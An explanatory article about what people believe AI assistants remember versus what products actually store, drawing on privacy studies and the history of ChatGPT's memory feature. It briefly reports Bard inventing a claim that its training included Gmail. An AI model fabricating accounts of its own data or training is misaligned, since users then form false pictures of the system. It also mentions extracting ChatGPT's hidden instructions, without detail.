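# What people think AI assistants remember, and what the systems keep

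## What an assistant can keep, and how people form a picture of it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. The company builds a product around the model, with accounts, a list of past chats, settings and storage. When a person tells an assistant something, the product may keep it after the exchange ends. Persistent state is anything kept this way that can affect a later reply or reach a later reader.

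Most people call all of this "memory". Companies and researchers do too, but they mean different things by it. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, complain that the word covers mechanisms at quite different levels. Their survey covers memory inside the model's architecture and leaves out systems that add text to the prompt, which is nearly everything a ChatGPT user would mean by the term.

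Users still have to act on some idea of what the assistant keeps when they decide whether to mention a diagnosis, whether to repeat an instruction they gave last week, or whether deleting a chat is enough. This idea is a mental model, a working picture of how a system behaves that a person uses to predict what it will do.

### The designer's picture and the user's

The usual account of how people form these pictures comes from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who distinguished three things in *Cognitive Engineering* (1986). The design model is the designer's conception of the system. The system image is everything the user meets, such as screens, buttons, error messages, help pages and manuals. The user's model is the picture the user builds. Norman's main claim was that users have no access to the design model, so they form their own by interpreting the system image, and designers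 can influence them only through that image. Since people often skip the documentation, they rely mostly on what the system displays in use.

An engineer may know that an assistant's transcripts, notes about the user and training data sit in separate stores with separate deletion processes. The user sees a text box, a list of chats and a settings page. From a delete button beside a chat, the user may reasonably guess that the chat is the only copy. Norman's later essay *Design as Communication* calls people "explanation machines": they make up stories to account for what they experience, and the stories are likely to be wrong when they have little evidence.

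Norman also counted a system's text output as part of the system image, and this matters more for an assistant than it did for the software of 1986. Users can ask an assistant what it remembers or how its maker trained it, and the model will generate a fluent answer whether or not the answer is true. Asking is a sensible way to find out, but a user who relies on a false answer will form a wrong picture of the system. In March 2023, Google's chatbot Bard told a user that its training data included Gmail. Willison (2023) recounts in *It's infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input* that the model had made this up and that Google firmly denied it.

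Norman thought a good system image was easiest to build for a specialised tool. A spreadsheet, for example, matches ideas an accountant already has. He thought building one might be impossible for a general-purpose system with many kinds of users, and assistants are among the most general kinds of software. In a footnote he raised a further concern, the model an intelligent program might build of its user, and some assistants now write such a model.

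Norman's earlier observations of people using pocket calculators also bear on what people think a machine remembers. For *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), he watched experienced users think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems, and all of them were unsure what each clear key erased. They pressed CLEAR several times before a new problem, even on machines that didn't need it. One person didn't want to clear the display halfway through a problem for fear of erasing the stored numbers too. Another avoided the memory function and wrote partial results on paper. Most had used several calculators and mixed up their features. Although the machines were simple, some with a single memory register, the same people feared both that old numbers would remain and that a keypress would erase too much.

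Norman also distinguished a person's mental model of a system from a researcher's model of that mental model. He wrote t for the system, C(t) for an accurate conceptual model of it, and M(t) for the person's mental model. Researchers never observe M(t) directly, so they infer a model of it, C(M(t)), from the person's answers and behaviour. To call a user mistaken, a researcher therefore needs both a fair reading of what the user believes and a correct C(t) to compare it with. A correct C(t) is hard to obtain when a company changes its product often or describes it only in outline.

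### How stored text gets back into a reply

*AI Meets Brain* (2025) sorts a language model's memory into three types by where it is held: in the weights, in the context window, or in external storage. The weights are numbers set during training, and they carry the model's general knowledge of language and the world. The context window is the text the model processes when it writes a reply. External storage is everything else the product holds, and it affects a reply only when some of it enters the context window.

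Conversations do not change the model's weights in the assistants people ordinarily use. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, describes the model as a stateless function, which takes in text, returns a continuation and is unchanged afterwards. He quotes Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, who said that tens of thousands of servers load the same model file, which "never changes". Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, still describes deployed models as largely static. Zhoubian and colleagues list several research designs that do update weights during use, including Titans and a method called end-to-end test-time training. Mainstream products do not currently work this way, but they could in the future.

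Although the model doesn't change, it can follow a conversation because the software sends it the earlier messages and replies along with each new message, and the model processes them all as one input. The assistant seems to remember the start of a chat because the model receives it again each time. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for users, says that every turn re-sends the whole context window.

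Memory across chats extends the same method. In an example from Anthropic's tutorial, a user states a preference on a Tuesday, and Claude writes it down as a note. When the user opens a new conversation on Thursday, the software inserts the note into the context before the user's first message. The model then has extra text to work from, which the user may not see, but it has learned nothing since Tuesday.

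Stored material can also reach the model through search. Software looks through old chats, files or a database for passages that seem relevant to the new message. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which the software turns what it has found into text and adds it to the prompt, making it part of the current context window. The software has to select a passage before the model can use it, so a product may hold a fact for years and never retrieve it, or retrieve it after the user has forgotten sharing it.

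### Where information can persist

| Place | What it holds | Can a later reply draw on it? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The current chat, plus instructions, notes and passages that the product adds | Yes, within the same chat | Starting a new chat; in long chats, early text may drop out or shrink to a summary |
| Transcript | The record of a past chat | Yes, if the user reopens the chat or the product searches past chats | Deleting the chat; archiving leaves it in place |
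| Saved memory | A short note about the user | Yes, in any chat that uses memory | Deleting the note itself |
| Synthesised memory | A description of the user that the system writes and revises from many chats | Yes, in any chat that uses memory | Deleting the description, and also the sources from which the system could write it again |
| Uploaded files | Documents, images and other material from the user | Yes, where the product has access to the file | Deleting the file, and any chat that contains passages from it |
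| Connected apps | Email, calendars or documents in another service | Yes, while the connection lasts | Disconnecting the app ends new access; chats that used the data need separate deletion |
| Trained weights | Patterns and facts from training text, which may include users' chats | Yes, for anyone who uses that model, though recall is unreliable | No ordinary user control; the company must edit or retrain the model |
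| Safety logs and backups | Copies for security, abuse investigation, legal duties or recovery | Not for ordinary personalisation | The end of the company's retention period |

The context window and the transcript are easy to confuse because they look the same on the screen, but in a long chat the window may not contain everything in the transcript. Anthropic's *Context windows* notes that a chat interface can run the window on a "first in, first out" basis, dropping the oldest messages as new ones arrive. Other products use compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation so far and continues from the summary, which may leave out details. A reply could therefore take no account of a sentence the user typed that morning, even though the user can still scroll up and read it.

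Information is difficult to remove mostly because there are copies of it. ChatGPT stores a saved memory separately from the chat it came from, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting the chat may not delete the memory. Disconnecting an app ends future access to its data, but OpenAI explains that conversations that already used the data remain. Agents, meaning assistants that carry out long tasks with some independence, also create working files, which a later session can load like any other document.

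Information in a model's weights, or parameters, is harder to inspect and change than information stored elsewhere. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares external memory with memory in the parameters. External stores allow explicit adding, revising and deleting, and give the best support for tracing where a memory came from. In parameters, a given item is hard to locate, removing it may require new edits or retraining, and support for audit and deletion is weakest. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes text that people can view and edit as separate units from information stored directly in the parameters. A settings page can list a user's notes one by one, but nobody can produce a comparable list of what that user's chats contributed to the weights.

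### Four questions about one nut allergy

When people ask whether an assistant "remembers" something, they tend to treat at least four questions as one: whether the company still holds the information, whether a later reply can use it, whether the user can see it, and whether the user can remove it.

Whether a system keeps information, uses it in replies and shows it to the user can vary independently. The system keeps a safety copy of a temporary chat, but ordinary replies can't draw on it and the user can't open it. With memory off, old transcripts stay visible in the chat list, but new chats don't use them. A detail in a synthesised memory may shape replies without appearing in the memory summary, which OpenAI describes as a high-level view. Removal also has several meanings. A deleted chat disappears from the user's account at once, but according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in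 ChatGPT*, permanent deletion follows later and has exceptions for security and legal obligations. Telling the assistant not to mention a subject again doesn't delete the original source.

Suppose that on Monday someone asks an assistant for a cake recipe and mentions a nut allergy. On Tuesday they ask for a biscuit recipe to take to the office, and the assistant suggests leaving out the almonds if nuts are a problem. Where did that suggestion come from?

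If the person continued Monday's chat, the product sent Monday's messages along with Tuesday's question, and no memory feature was involved. If Tuesday's chat was new, the system may have written a saved memory on Monday, such as "has a nut allergy", and inserted it on Tuesday. It may instead have searched the chat history and found Monday's message. It may also have revised its synthesised memory overnight, so that its general description of the person now includes the foods they avoid. Or the fact may have come from another source, such as a medical form the person uploaded in spring or an email to a caterer in a connected account, in which case Monday's remark made no difference.

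The model may also have had nothing about this person in its context window. Advice on baking for an office often mentions nuts, so a model trained on a lot of such advice will warn strangers about nuts too, and to the user the warning will look just like memory.

Monday's chat did not change the model overnight. If the company trains on chats, the remark about the allergy might contribute to a later model, but training is a slow, separate process and would be a poor way to attach a fact to one person's account.

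If the person then deletes Monday's chat, the system can no longer use the transcript as a source for future replies. A saved memory could survive, and so could the medical form and the email. The synthesised memory may or may not change at its next revision, depending on the product and on what else the system has to write from. If Wednesday's reply doesn't mention the allergy, that is weak evidence that the information has gone. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT can use dietary preferences to refine a web search for restaurants, so the allergy could determine which places appear without being mentioned in the reply.

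### Three kinds of error

Users can underestimate how much an assistant keeps between chats. Someone who thinks each new chat starts blank might mention a friend's illness on Monday and be startled when the assistant brings it up on Tuesday in front of a colleague. In May 2024, Willison could still tell readers that every new chat started blank, except for the notes saved by ChatGPT's new memory feature. That is still a fair description of the model, but users can no longer assume it holds for the products.

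The opposite error is to expect too much. Willison had heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to "train" a better bot, without success. This error could cause physical harm if someone mentions an allergy once and then trusts every recipe. They are relying on the system to keep the fact, retrieve it and apply it, and any of these steps can fail.

The third error is to be wrong about where the information is stored. A person may believe that the assistant learned about the allergy through training, and so turn off the setting that lets the company train on chats. The saved memory stays, so the reminders continue. Because the person correctly expects the assistant to bring up the allergy again, a survey that asks only whether it remembers past chats would not detect the error. Willison saw something similar in companies that banned chatbots because they believed a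 model instantly memorises whatever staff type and could repeat it to other customers. He thought the caution was partly justified, since providers may log prompts and may train on them later, but a ban based on instant learning targets the wrong mechanism.

All three errors affect informed consent and informed oversight. Informed consent, leaving aside its legal conditions, means agreeing to let a system keep and use information while understanding what it will keep, for what purpose, and how to withdraw. Informed oversight means checking and correcting a system while knowing what information it is acting on. The misplaced belief about the allergy undermines both. The person withdrew from training and thought they had withdrawn from memory. If the note is wrong or out of date, they will correct one recipe after another while the note stays in place.

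## What studies of deletion, private browsing and smart speakers found before 2022

People misjudged what computers keep long before they had chatbots. Researchers in usable privacy, the study of how ordinary people understand and use privacy tools, documented these mistakes for email, social media, web browsers and smart speakers. They also tested some obvious remedies, with mixed results.

### Copies behind the delete button

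Murillo, Kramm and colleagues (2018), in *If I press delete, it's gone*, asked 22 people in Germany to draw what happens after they press "delete" and to explain the drawing as they made it. Participants drew deletion in general, then the deletion of an email and of a social media post. The researchers, all at Google, also asked seven data deletion specialists in focus groups what a lay person would benefit from knowing.

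Four of the 22 participants described deletion only as it appears on the screen, where the user ticks an email, presses the button and is done within seconds. The other 18 knew that something also happens out of sight, though many used "server" and "cloud" interchangeably and two included satellites in their explanations. One man imagined that a second, "trash" server receives the deleted data, but he had no idea what happened to it there.

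Most participants knew that deletion has a hidden stage, but they knew much less about what can survive it. The specialists listed six things worth knowing, and the researchers gave participants credit for even a brief or inaccurate mention of each. Eighteen people mentioned the hidden stage and 16 mentioned that deletion takes time, but only seven mentioned backups and seven mentioned copies that other people hold. Only one person mentioned the other two, which were anonymisation, where the company cuts the link between the data and the user, and derived information, meaning what a service has worked out from the data. In the specialists' example of derived information, a user deletes a song from a playlist, but the service's profile of their musical taste still reflects it. Something very similar can happen when someone deletes a chat that has already contributed to a synthesised memory.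 None of the published interview questions was directly about derived information, so some participants may have understood it without thinking to mention it.

Five people erred in the other direction, thinking complete deletion was impossible. One said, "I think that no data is really deleted." The study can't show how many of the 22 participants were wrong about their own email provider, because the researchers compared their explanations with the specialists' general list and sorted them by complexity rather than accuracy.

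In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) could judge more definitely which owners were wrong, because they asked about particular products with a known policy. In February 2019, Amazon and Google indefinitely kept recordings of what people said to their speakers, unless the user deleted them. The team surveyed 116 owners through a browser extension that played back some of each owner's own recordings, which the researchers never heard. When asked what happened to the audio after a request, 48.3% of owners correctly answered that the company kept it indefinitely, while 41.4% thought it was kept only temporarily, 4.3% thought nothing was kept, and 6.0% were unsure.

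Both companies had a web page where owners could review and delete recordings. Of the 116 owners, 56% didn't know the page existed. Among those who did, 45% didn't know they could delete recordings there. About 8% of all respondents had ever deleted a recording.

Some owners knew they could delete recordings but had never done so. They said they had seen nothing they needed to delete, and one called the household's uses of the speaker "extremely mundane". Asked about specific recordings, owners wanted to delete only 25.7% of them but considered permanent storage unacceptable for 47.4%. If they could choose the period, 77.8% of owners said they would probably turn on automatic deletion. They were more protective of children and guests than of themselves, and one parent was "kind of shocked" to hear a son's voice in a recording.

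Owners could also be wrong about who had access to their recordings. While 71.6% believed nobody else in the household did, up to 27.6% of respondents may have been mistaken, because someone else at home had the speaker's app, possibly linked to the same account. The survey covered only primary users willing to install the researchers' extension, so it probably missed people who merely lived with a speaker and some of the most cautious owners.

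### Explaining a feature in words

Private browsing is a good test of whether people learn what a system keeps when the company tells them, because browsers display an explanation of the mode each time a user opens a private window. The mode stops the browser from keeping a history of the session on the device, which helps hide the session from other people who use the same computer. Websites, employers and internet providers can still record what the user does.

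In *Your Secrets Are Safe*, Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tested whether browsers' explanations of private mode work. They asked 460 people in the United States to imagine a new browser named Onyx and showed each one of 13 texts about its private mode. Twelve came from real browsers, with the name changed. The thirteenth, the control, was deliberately uninformative. It said that the mode "protects your privacy" and that engineers had designed it carefully. Participants then predicted what would happen in 20 situations and could reopen the text at any time.

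| Situation in private mode | What happens | Share who got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user searches Google while logged in | Google can link the searches to the account | 56.3% |
| The user downloads a file, then checks the browser's download list | The list omits the file, except in Brave | 51.7% |
| A website tries to estimate the user's location | It can | 40.2% |
| The user browses on an employer's network | The employer can track the browsing | 37.0% |
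| The user meets a virus or other malware | Protection is the same as in standard mode | 27.1% |
| The user browses through an internet provider | The provider can track the browsing | 22.0% |
| The user opens the history menu after the session | The menu omits the pages | 5.2% |
| The user looks for a downloaded file after the session | The file is still on the computer | 2.8% |

Participants mostly understood the effects of private mode that they could see on their own machine, but were worse at predicting what happened elsewhere. Of those who got the question about logged-in searches wrong, 144 reasoned that private mode keeps no search history, confusing the browser's record with Google's. One woman had tested her theory by searching for something in private mode. Google didn't later suggest it, so she concluded that Google had not kept the search, though according to Wu and colleagues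 it probably had.

The explanations made little difference. On the 14 situations with a clear right answer, people who read the empty control text got 10.4 right on average, while readers of Chrome's current and previous desktop texts got 11.1 and 11.3. These were the only statistically significant gains, and the evidence for them is modest, with p-values of about 0.03 in a model that compared twelve texts with the control.

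Individual sentences in a browser's description of private mode could matter more than the averages suggest. Firefox's desktop description warned that an employer or internet provider could still know which pages the user visited. Its mobile description left out the warning and advertised tracker blocking. Among people who read the desktop description, 17.1% thought private mode would stop an employer from tracking them, compared with 45.7% of those who read the mobile one. For internet providers, the figures were 5.9% and 37.1%.

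Accurate text could also mislead people. The desktop Firefox text was correct that the browser would keep downloads, but 77.1% of those who read it wrongly expected the browser to keep its list of downloads too, compared with 32.4% of those who read the empty text. The people who made this mistake after reading the Firefox text seem to have guessed that if the files stayed, the list would too.

These were favourable conditions, since the researchers paid participants and told them to read the text. Despite the explanation, the feature's name misled some participants, who reasoned that a website could not collect their IP address because that would defeat the purpose of a "private" mode. *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode*, a later three-part study, also found that most participants had incorrect mental models of the mode, and that browsers' interfaces for it broke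 established design guidelines.

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) had already used a music recommender to test whether longer explanations do better. They distinguished an explanation's soundness, the extent to which each part of it is true of the system, from its completeness, the extent to which it covers the whole system. For example, "we delete this chat" is sound if the company deletes the chat, but incomplete if a note taken from the chat is kept.

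The recommender found listeners with tastes similar to the participant's, then chose songs using 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as a song's tempo or energy. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to the songs while a researcher gave them explanations on paper. The fullest version described the actual set of trees, the recommender's certainty, all 15 similar listeners and the process from start to finish. Another version was just as complete but replaced the trees with a single test on one feature, much like the one-line reasons that commercial services give. A third was accurate but covered less, and a fourth was moderately accurate and moderately complete.

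After each song, the researcher asked participants why the system had chosen it, and participants answered more questions at the end. Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's mental model by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones. Readers of the fullest version earned three of the four highest scores, and only they correctly described how the system selected songs. Most readers of the middling version scored near the bottom. The team had expected the middling version to work best and the fullest to overload people. They concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, although very unsound explanations took more mental effort and lost people's trust.

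With 17 people spread over four versions, this result is only suggestive. The scoring may also have favoured the fullest explanation, which gave its readers more correct things to repeat. A researcher sat with each participant and asked questions, so the study shows that people can follow a full explanation when they pay attention to it. People opening a private window usually just want to browse, so they may pay less attention.

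### Showing people the record

A company can also show people the stored data itself. Google has done this since 2016 with My Activity, a page that lists users' searches, videos watched, places and other actions, and where they can delete these records or stop the collection. Farke, Balash and colleagues (2021), in *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?*, asked 153 people in the United States how concerned they were about Google's data collection and how often they benefited from it. The participants then explored their own My Activity page for two minutes, answered questions about up to nine of their past activities, and rated their concern and benefit again.

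Only 36% of participants had visited the page before. Most already knew that Google collected data, but many had not known how much it collected or in how much detail. A third were surprised, and one participant said, "It's an awful lot of my life on that page." Three quarters agreed that the page helped them understand what Google collects.

Participants also became less worried on balance. Concern fell for 40%, stayed the same for 45% and rose for 15%. Perceived benefit rose for 29% and fell for 10%. The same team described this result as contrary to expectations in *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2024).

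Farke and colleagues suggest that people felt more in control once they could see and delete the data. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing the page. The people who were most concerned at the start were the most likely to become less concerned, and some of that drop would have happened anyway, because anyone at the top of a scale can only stay there or move down.

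The page listed what people had done but not what Google had inferred from it, and it did not describe possible risks. A fifth of participants suspected that Google held more than the page showed, and one complained that it showed "what I have done but not how they are using it". People could therefore leave the page understanding the raw record better but wrongly reassured about everything else.

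At the end of the survey, 26% of participants said they planned to use Google's products differently. Asked whether they would change a setting, 37% said they would, 37% said they would not and 26% were unsure. One participant explained their answer by saying, "I have better things to do with my time". The researchers did not check whether anyone followed through on these intentions.

Long lists may be part of the difficulty. *Understanding and Improving Usability of Data Dashboards for Simplified Privacy Control*, a 2022 study of people who used Google's voice assistant, found that My Activity did not help long-time users manage their privacy effectively, but that showing them even one sensitive item made the dashboard significantly more usable. Similarly, hearing one recording of a child made storage concrete for the parent in the speaker survey, which thousands of weather requests probably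 would not have done.

### When control leads people to disclose more

A dashboard that makes people feel in control may lead them to share more. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013), in *Misplaced Confidences*, compared this to the argument that drivers who wear seat belts take more risks. They distinguished three stages of control over information: releasing it, deciding who can access it, and limiting how those people use it. Most of the harm comes from use, but privacy settings mainly offer control over release and access.

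In their first experiment, 132 students filled in profiles for a planned campus networking site. They could skip any of the 40 questions, some of which were intrusive. The researchers told one group that the site would publish every profile, and told the other that it would publish a random half. Random selection halved the chance that anyone would see a student's answers, but it made students more guarded. They answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the group that expected every profile to be published.

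The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied the audience. Some students read that only other students would see the site, and others read that faculty would see it too. Adding faculty made students noticeably less willing to answer intrusive questions when a lottery decided publication, but had a much smaller effect when publication was certain. Students who faced the lottery with only other students as the audience reported more concern about privacy than students who expected certain publication to both students and faculty.

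Brandimarte and colleagues interpret the lottery as a loss of control, and students in the second experiment reported feeling less control under it. But students whose profiles were certain to be published could not choose whether the site published them either. The difference was that they knew what would happen, so some of the effect may come from a dislike of not knowing. The lottery also reduced any benefit from answering. The team checked whether students under the lottery made less effort, and found no significant difference in how much they wrote in reply to open questions.

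The third experiment is more directly relevant to privacy settings because it gave people more control over the release of their information and who could access it. Carnegie Mellon University (2012), where the three researchers worked, summarised the overall finding as people with more privacy controls sharing more sensitive information with larger and possibly riskier audiences. A person who shares more because they can really delete the information later may be better off. The danger is that people treat control over one stage of handling their information as protection at every stage.

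### What carries over to chatbots

The findings about people confusing one data store with another apply most directly to AI assistants. Participants mistook the browser's history for Google's, much as a chatbot user might mistake the chat list for everything the company holds. The findings about wording probably apply too. A delete dialog that mentions only the chat could mislead people about saved memories, just as Firefox's accurate sentence about downloads misled people about the download list. The warning about employers suggests that designers should name the specific point users are likely to get wrong.

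The percentages in these studies describe other products and do not apply to chatbots, whose users researchers surveyed directly in 2026. Speaker owners' indifference to deletion may not apply either, because it depended on how little most of their recordings revealed. People tell chatbots about illnesses, quarrels and money, often at length. Because these conversations reveal more, the way control affects what people disclose could also matter more for chatbots. The experiments with students used a survey form, however, so they cannot show how large that effect would be in conversation.

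The largest difference between these older systems and an assistant with synthesised memory is what the user can inspect. My Activity listed things people had done, and 92% of participants could recall a recent search when they saw it. A synthesised memory is a description of the user written by the assistant, which browsers and speakers do not produce. It may combine remarks from many chats, and it may be wrong. Recognising an old search is much easier than working out why an assistant has described you as anxious about money, or which chats you would have to delete to make it stop.

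## From chats that started afresh to saved notes, 2022 to 2024

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, each new chat started without any information from earlier ones. A teacher who had described her class on Monday had to describe it again on Tuesday, unless she reopened Monday's chat. ChatGPT could also lose the beginning of a long chat. In *ChatGPT forgets everything after a few hours?*, an early thread on OpenAI's user forum, people complained that they had to restate earlier details with each follow-up question. According to OpenAI's website, ChatGPT could usually remember about 3,000 words of a conversation. That limit applied at any hour, but one user who had read about it blamed overloaded servers instead, because ChatGPT had remembered everything at three in the morning.

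OpenAI, meanwhile, kept the transcripts. Users could reopen them from a list beside the chat, and OpenAI could train later models on them unless users opted out. The company includes information from users among its sources of training data in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. It still tells users on its general help page, *What is ChatGPT?*, that it can't delete specific prompts from their history, and asks them not to share anything sensitive.

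"It forgets me" and "they keep what I type" were both true, because the model used only the text of the current chat, while the company stored past chats too. People went wrong when they assumed that the model could use everything the company kept, or that the company kept only what the model could use. If ChatGPT couldn't recall on Tuesday a medical question asked on Monday, the user had some reason to think the question was gone, although the transcript was still on OpenAI's servers. A user who knew about the servers might wrongly expect the assistant to know them well by now.

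### Chatting and training

By May 2024, Willison suspected that one of the most common misconceptions about chatbots was that they learn directly from everything people type. He thought the mistake was easy to make because chatbots imitate people, and people learn from what they hear. Computers also have better memories than people, so it seems odd that one would take part in a conversation and learn nothing from it.

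OpenAI's wording could encourage the same idea. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company writes that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", and that sharing content helps its models become "better at solving your specific problems". Both statements can be true of models that OpenAI trains later, but readers could easily take them to mean that chatting with ChatGPT will soon improve its replies to them in particular.

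Even when a company trains a later model on chats, that model doesn't store the transcripts, and most remarks probably leave nothing that anyone could recover. But models memorise some passages of their training text, including personal details, and researchers have extracted such passages with specially written prompts. One user's details could therefore appear in the later model's reply to someone else.

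The belief in instant learning also makes people distrust opt-outs. Willison compares opting out to accidentally telling a friend some gossip and then asking them to disregard it, even though the friend can't unhear it. Someone who thinks a model learns from a conversation as it happens will find a "do not train" setting just as implausible. But if training is a separate job, the setting only has to keep some files out of it, which is routine for software.

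This makes the opt-out feasible, but users still have to trust the company to apply it. Willison called the AI companies notoriously secretive, and he thought OpenAI's statement that it may use content to improve its services left its practice unclear. OpenAI also applies the opt-out only to new conversations, so a person who opts out after a year of use may already have contributed a year of chats.

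### What users thought in 2023

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 chatbot users, 18 of whom used ChatGPT. Participants brought at least three of their own conversations and explained what they had shared and why. They then drew how they thought the system produced a reply and how they thought the company used their input to improve the system.

Eight people thought ChatGPT searched the internet or a database for keywords and combined the results. Six, all with technical backgrounds, correctly described a single trained model that generates a reply word by word. Four saw the process as more or less magic.

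Their ideas about how the system improved mattered more for privacy. Eight people thought the system used their input only to tell whether a reply had been good, so that it could give more replies like it. One of them couldn't see how the zip code in her prompt could affect anyone's future replies. Companies do use ratings in training, but they can train on the text of the prompt too, and a model may memorise that text. Ten people expected, more accurately, that the system would learn from their actual words.

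Two of those ten thought the learning was personal to them. One had noticed that the replies got much better as a conversation went on, and concluded that ChatGPT was adapting its model to her. The more likely cause was the growing transcript in the context window. The other didn't want to lend anyone her account in case their messages spoiled the model's training. She had no private model for their messages to alter, though lending the account would have exposed her transcripts.

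Beliefs about memory also changed how people worked. One man had ChatGPT proofread an unpublished paper one or a few sentences at a time because he worried that it might remember the whole thing. If he used one account, OpenAI would still have received all the pieces. The same man had once typed a classmate's name into a program using Copilot, an AI coding tool, and it filled in the classmate's school ID number. He thought the number had leaked from the training data, which is possible, but it could also have come from another file in his project.

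Only three of the 19 mentioned the risk of memorisation before the interviewers did. When the team explained it to the others, four were surprised and became more worried, but most were not. Some said they had shared nothing sensitive. One was relaxed because strangers who saw her details in a reply would not know whether they were true.

Fourteen of the 19 participants had not heard of the opt-out. The team didn't ask one of the other five about it because he used Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In August 2023, opting out of training in ChatGPT's settings also turned off chat history, and several people were reluctant to do it because they wanted to keep their old chats. OpenAI offered a separate form that stopped training without affecting chat history, but the link was in a help article, and none of the participants found it without help. Zhang, Jia and colleagues called this a dark pattern,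 meaning a design that steers people away from a choice they might prefer.

Because one switch controlled both history and training, users could also reasonably but wrongly conclude that the saved chats and the training data were the same thing. The opt-out covered the whole account, but six participants expected it to apply to one conversation at a time, as a private browsing window applies to one session.

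The team also read 200 ChatGPT conversations that users of a browser extension had shared, apparently without expecting them to become public. People had disclosed names, diagnoses, business plans and other people's details, and in some conversations they revealed more as ChatGPT asked for it. The team chose many of the conversations because they contained personal information, so the sample can't show how common such disclosure was.

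### Leaving the company out of the picture

People can also be wrong about who receives their information. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 people in the United States, aged 18 to 62, to start booking a hotel with two chatbots. One was Google's Gemini, called Bard when the study began, working with Google Hotels. The other was ChatGPT with a plug-in that connected it to the travel site Expedia. Participants used a shared account and made-up personal details, then drew where they thought the information went.

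With ChatGPT, all 21 drew their information going to the chatbot and from there to Expedia, and none included OpenAI. With Gemini, nine drew a similar route through the chatbot to Google Hotels, while the other twelve included Google itself. Four of these twelve thought Gemini did most of the work and passed information to Google, four saw Gemini as an interface to Google, and four thought the two were the same.

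Twenty people had privacy concerns about Gemini and five had concerns about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how familiar and visible Expedia was. Participants noticed its logo and felt they knew what came next, whereas Google's own services blended together.

The task probably also explains part of the difference. ChatGPT gave people a link and left them to finish on Expedia, and six participants thought ChatGPT needed no privacy notice because it had not asked them for anything sensitive. The team also asked where data travelled during a booking, not what anyone kept afterwards. Still, someone who leaves OpenAI out of the drawing can't show it storing a transcript, and has no reason to wonder how long OpenAI keeps one.

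### How a saved memory worked

On 13 February 2024, OpenAI began testing a memory feature with a small share of ChatGPT's users. On 29 April, it opened the feature to all paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers outside Europe and Korea, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI introduces "Memory" feature for ChatGPT Plus users* (2024). Free users in general did not get it until 5 September.

The model itself did not change. Willison (2024) got ChatGPT to print the hidden instructions that OpenAI placed at the start of each conversation, and found that they now described a tool named "bio", with which the model could "persist information across conversations". One of the examples in OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), about a parent and a birthday card, shows how the tool would be used:

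1. A parent mentions to ChatGPT that she has a toddler who loves jellyfish. She may ask it to remember this, or she may just say it in passing.
2. The model, which has the description of the tool in its context window, either generates a note addressed to "bio" or does not. No fixed rule guarantees a note for every fact worth keeping.
3. If there is a note, the product stores it in a list that belongs to the account, apart from the transcript. The parent can open the list in the settings.
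4. When she starts another chat, the product adds the stored notes to the model's context window, out of her sight.
5. She asks for help with her daughter's birthday card. The model has the note among its input, and suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

Everything else in the first chat remained only in its transcript. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in *Dreaming*, its 2026 announcement of a newer memory system. Saved memories had depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip in July, and OpenAI compared the result to talking with someone who jots down a few points and forgets the rest. Notes also went out of date, since a note about the July trip would still be there in August.

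Whether ChatGPT would remember an allergy was especially uncertain. *ChatGPT is going to start remembering personal details about you now* (Metz, 2024) opened with an avocado allergy as an example of something ChatGPT might now remember indefinitely. But OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from noting sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. This protected privacy, but someone who had read the story could mention an allergy once and expect ChatGPT to remember it, without knowing that they had to ask.

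When OpenAI launched the feature, it said that ChatGPT could pick up details by itself, but a later help page, *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, defines saved memories as details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. A user who read only the later page would not expect to find notes they had never asked for.

Users could delete a single note or clear the whole list. They could also turn the feature off, which stopped ChatGPT from writing new notes or using old ones, or open a temporary chat, which at that time used no memories and was not used for training. Android Authority reported that by the end of April, after feedback from the test, ChatGPT also displayed a notice whenever it updated its memory. It did not display one when it used a note in a reply.

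OpenAI also reserved the right to train on saved notes, as it did with chats, unless the user opted out. This made the confusion between memory and training harder to clear up. Someone who said "it remembers me because it trains on me" was wrong about how the assistant produced its next reply, though the company could use the same information for both memory and training.

### People who had not noticed the notes

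Two interview studies soon looked at how people understood the new feature. Shuning Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, not the Zhang who led the 2023 interviews, was the lead author of both.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 Chinese users of AI chatbots for *Ghost of the past*. They recruited participants on a university campus and through other participants, and the average age was 22.6. All but one had used ChatGPT, and many also used Chinese assistants such as Kimi. The interviewers asked participants how they thought the chatbots' memory worked, explained how it actually worked, and then asked what they wanted from it.

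Only five of the 40 showed that they understood long-term memory, which lasts from one chat to another. Some thought memory stayed within a single chat, and others thought ChatGPT could share it with other users. A typical comment was "I never considered GPT has this function before this day".

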